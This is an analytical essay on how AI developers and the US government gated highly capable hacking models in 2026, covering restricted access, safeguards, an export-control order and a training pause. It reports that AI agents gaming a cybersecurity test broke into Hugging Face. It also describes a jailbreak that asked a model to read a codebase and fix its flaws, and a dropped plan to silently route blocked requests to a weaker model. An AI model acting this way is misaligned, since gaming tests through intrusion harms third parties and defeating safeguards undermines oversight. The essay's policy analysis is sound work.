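On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not release to the public. In internal tests, the model had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, including some that human reviewers had missed for decades, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic spent six months warning the world about AI*. Anthropic gave the model to about 50 vetted partners under its Project Glasswing programme.

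The group was small because the same ability helps both attackers and defenders. A software company that finds a flaw first can fix it before anybody exploits it. Restricting the model therefore gave defenders a head start, which withholding it from everyone would not have done. The head start is useful only if the partners fix flaws quickly and their customers install the fixes.

Restricting a model to approved holders does not determine how they use it. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, cites a Financial Times report that the US National Security Agency was using Mythos to conduct cyberattacks. That use is hard to describe as helping companies repair their software. The newsletter also reports that Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations, roughly quadrupling the original group.

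Nine weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic described the model's capabilities as similar to those of Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, compared with 45.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic was therefore releasing a level of ability that it had recently considered too dangerous for the public. It justified the release by pointing to the new safeguards, since the ability itself was no less dangerous.

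Anthropic states that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat those safeguards. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one technique that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. The company expected people to find narrower jailbreaks and relied on monitoring to catch them. It began keeping customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate attacks, a change that some customers disliked.

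Fable 5 also had limits on helping to develop rival frontier models. Anthropic at first planned to hide these limits by having a weaker model answer blocked requests without telling the user. It dropped this plan after complaints (Fortune, 2026). The complaints were justified on safety as well as commercial grounds. A researcher testing Fable 5 could have unknowingly measured the weaker model and underestimated Fable 5's capabilities.

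### The export-control order

The US government intervened three days after the release. Its order of 12 June gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence. As the company understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws.

Accounts differ on where the warning came from. The Center for AI Safety mentions reports that researchers at Amazon found the technique, while The Next Web describes a technique that somebody had published on the social network X on 10 June. Both could be true. Either way, outsiders seem to have found a weakness very soon after the release, despite the thousands of hours of testing. Evidence from a restricted stage is often a poor guide to what happens when everyone has access, as the FDA also found with the contraceptive pill Opill.

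The main dispute was over how much the technique added to what people could already do. Anthropic (2026) later named eight other models that could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, two OpenAI models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If Anthropic was right, the order kept foreigners away from an ability they could get from a Chinese company, so its benefit was close to zero, however dangerous the ability was.

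The Center for AI Safety, on the other side, makes a reasonable case for government intervention. Anthropic itself had judged the version without safeguards too risky to release. If people could easily get round the safeguards, Fable 5 would pose much the same risk, and governments routinely intervene when other technologies pose risks of that size.

Which side is right depends on whether the technique worked only on routine flaws or could have been extended to harder ones. Anthropic's comparison with other models covers only the demonstration the company saw. Officials may have had better evidence, but they have not published any, so outsiders have no good way to judge the decision.

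Anthropic also warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, since every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. This is a good argument against a general recall rule, but it is less persuasive for the most capable hacking model on the market, which a government might sensibly hold to a stricter standard.

Access came back in stages. By 15 June Anthropic had sent senior staff to negotiate with the Commerce Department. On 26 June, according to The Decoder, the government approved a group of US organisations to use Mythos 5. The model was still limited to them when Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

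The government had thus moved from testing a model before release to approving who could hold the less restricted version. A specific licence for nuclear material also depends on the holder. But a company that wants to store plutonium can read the thresholds and the required protections in advance, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what the government required.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider how they would check users' nationality. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving its American customers, though its foreign staff would still have lost access to its models.

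### The unpublished federal framework

Executive Order 14409 was issued only about a week before Fable 5 was released, so the order's 30-day period of early government access could not have been completed by then. Anthropic had still given officials access for testing in the weeks before the release.

It is hard to tell how the order has worked since then. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported in mid-October that the administration had still not released its framework for reviewing models. Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to see it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. No public version seems to have appeared since.

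Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system. The order does not require developers to take part, but the June episode showed that the government can take a model away from its users within hours. Developers may therefore not feel free to refuse a review or ignore its result, even if no official threatens them. The review could then work like a licence, but without the published criteria and rights of appeal that a licensing law normally includes.

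The administration's answer is that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The June restrictions also rested on separate national security powers that predate the order.

That describes the order correctly but does not fully answer the objection, because a company deciding whether to cooperate has to consider everything the government can do to it. Secrecy about the tests may be justified, but it is hard to see why the definition of which models are subject to review should also be secret. The Center for AI Safety adds that officials reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main civilian testing body for AI, to stop publishing its evaluations. If so, outsiders have lost one of their few checks on the reviews.

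Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that two days before the June order, Amodei had asked for the government to have the power to block or reverse unsafe releases. Some people therefore saw the company's complaint about the order as hypocritical. The complaint was consistent with his request, because Anthropic had asked for a transparent legal process based on technical facts and objected to an order that, in its view, did not follow one.

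### GPT-6 Astra

In July 2026, AI agents trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its model training.

OpenAI also paused before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It rated the model Critical for cybersecurity, the first time it had used the top tier of its Preparedness Framework in that area. It then released a general version and reserved the strongest cyber functions for selected users. GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Astra followed, and GPT-6.2 Astra also has a Critical rating.

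A Critical rating therefore did not keep the model off the market. Biosafety levels work differently, since a BSL-4 virus is not released to the public with its most dangerous properties disabled. OpenAI can block the model's most dangerous capabilities because it hosts the model. As with Fable 5, whether this is adequate containment depends on how well the blocks resist jailbreaks.

A company that rates its own model Critical is more believable than one that rates its model safe, because the higher rating brings obligations. But a Critical rating also partly serves OpenAI's interests, because security firms and governments want the best hacking model they can get, and they learn from the rating that OpenAI has one.

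On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported an outside check in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never done so, so the test distinguishes between models in different tiers. The institute concluded that the result supported the Critical rating.

The test was easier than a real attack in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. The institute had also switched off the models' safeguards. This was the right way to check the rating, but it leaves open whether the public versions are safe enough, because that depends on the safeguards. The report came out after the release, so its publication could not have informed OpenAI's decision.

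A British institute was able to test two of the most capable American models, so the federal framework apparently does not prevent all sharing with foreign governments. This may partly answer one of Conner's questions.

### The pause of November 2026

On 30 November Amodei announced several restrictions at once, and news reports sometimes merged them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, but in Amodei's essay the six weeks apply to the training of the next model, and the pause in release has no fixed length. The four main steps were:

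| Step | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release | New frontier models | Until Anthropic has improved its misuse classifiers |
| Limited internal use | One frontier model | During further testing and improvements to monitoring and controls |
| Delayed training | The main training of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model for research to make later models more capable | 14 days after training each such model |

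Only the pause in general release concerns which tier the public's next model goes into. It does not withdraw models that people already use. The training delay does not affect those models either (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Amodei's stated reason for the release pause was that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. He wrote that it had delayed some launches, but did not name the models in the quoted passage. Nobody outside the company can tell how good the classifiers must become before it starts releasing new models again.

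The training delay was meant instead to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Amodei said that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, after moving dozens in recent months.

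Amodei argued that six weeks is a substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). A six-week pause would cut a three-month lead by about half. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (reported in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). At that rate, a six-week pause gives up about as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have the year before.

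There is no agreed answer to the philosopher's question of how slow is slow enough, but some critics think this is far too fast. The mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver has to stop, not just slow down. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is especially scathing about the 14-day wait. If models improved themselves over six more generations, as the essay supposes, the waits would add up to only 84 days. The actual delay to progress might be shorter, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait.

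The pause seems to have done little harm to Anthropic's share price. Ortutay reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's movement can have many causes, and the company could still lose customers later because of the delay. But the rise is weak evidence against the view that investors will always punish a company for slowing down.

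### How much the cases can prove

No catastrophe is known to have followed any of these releases, but this is only weak evidence that such releases are safe. Suppose we count six releases and treat them as independent, each with the same chance *r* of a catastrophe. The chance of seeing none is (1 − *r*)^6, which is still 5% when *r* is about 39%. The record is therefore compatible with an unacceptably high risk. A nuclear regulator with six accident-free years at one power plant would have the same problem, but could also draw on the records of hundreds of other plants.

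The cases are also not very independent of each other. Anthropic made most of the decisions and used similar classifiers each time, so a fault in its method could affect all of them. The cases from 2026 mainly concern hacking ability, which makes them less informative about biological weapons, where testers cannot simply give a model a simulated target and see whether it succeeds.

The record is harder to interpret because the developer classified its own models. It chose the tests, judged the results and decided when its safeguards were adequate. It explained these decisions in detail, but it had a stake in the outcome. The one exception is the June order, which came from a government that had no model to sell but gave no public reasons.

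Competition affected the rules as well as the decisions. In February, when Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", according to The Next Web. Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do.

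Anthropic also defended Fable 5 partly by comparison, arguing that safeguards brought the model's risks down to those of models already on the market. This is a sensible argument for one release, since withholding a product does little good if people can get the same thing elsewhere. But if every developer uses it, one careless release lowers the standard for all the others. The nuclear thresholds avoid this problem because 5 kg of highly enriched uranium is in Category I regardless of how much anyone else has.

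The hardest problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the tiers. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026, there might have been a wave of attacks, or defenders might have fixed more flaws because more of them had the model. Rogers could compare reclassified medical devices with similar devices that stayed in their class, but no equivalent of Mythos Preview went on general release on the same day.

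The 19 days without Fable 5 provide little evidence of how much the model contributed to attacks, even though every customer lost access at once. People could switch to other models, which Anthropic maintained could reproduce the technique that caused the order. A fall in attacks would have been hard to detect even if the order had worked, and an unchanged number of attacks would not show that Fable 5 was harmless.

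The effect of Project Glasswing may be easier to measure. After a safe delay, its partners could publish which flaws they found with Mythos and when they fixed them. Researchers could then check how many of those flaws attackers later tried to exploit, and how many of the attempts came after the fix. This would give a rough count of the attacks that the head start prevented, though it would not show what an open release would have done.
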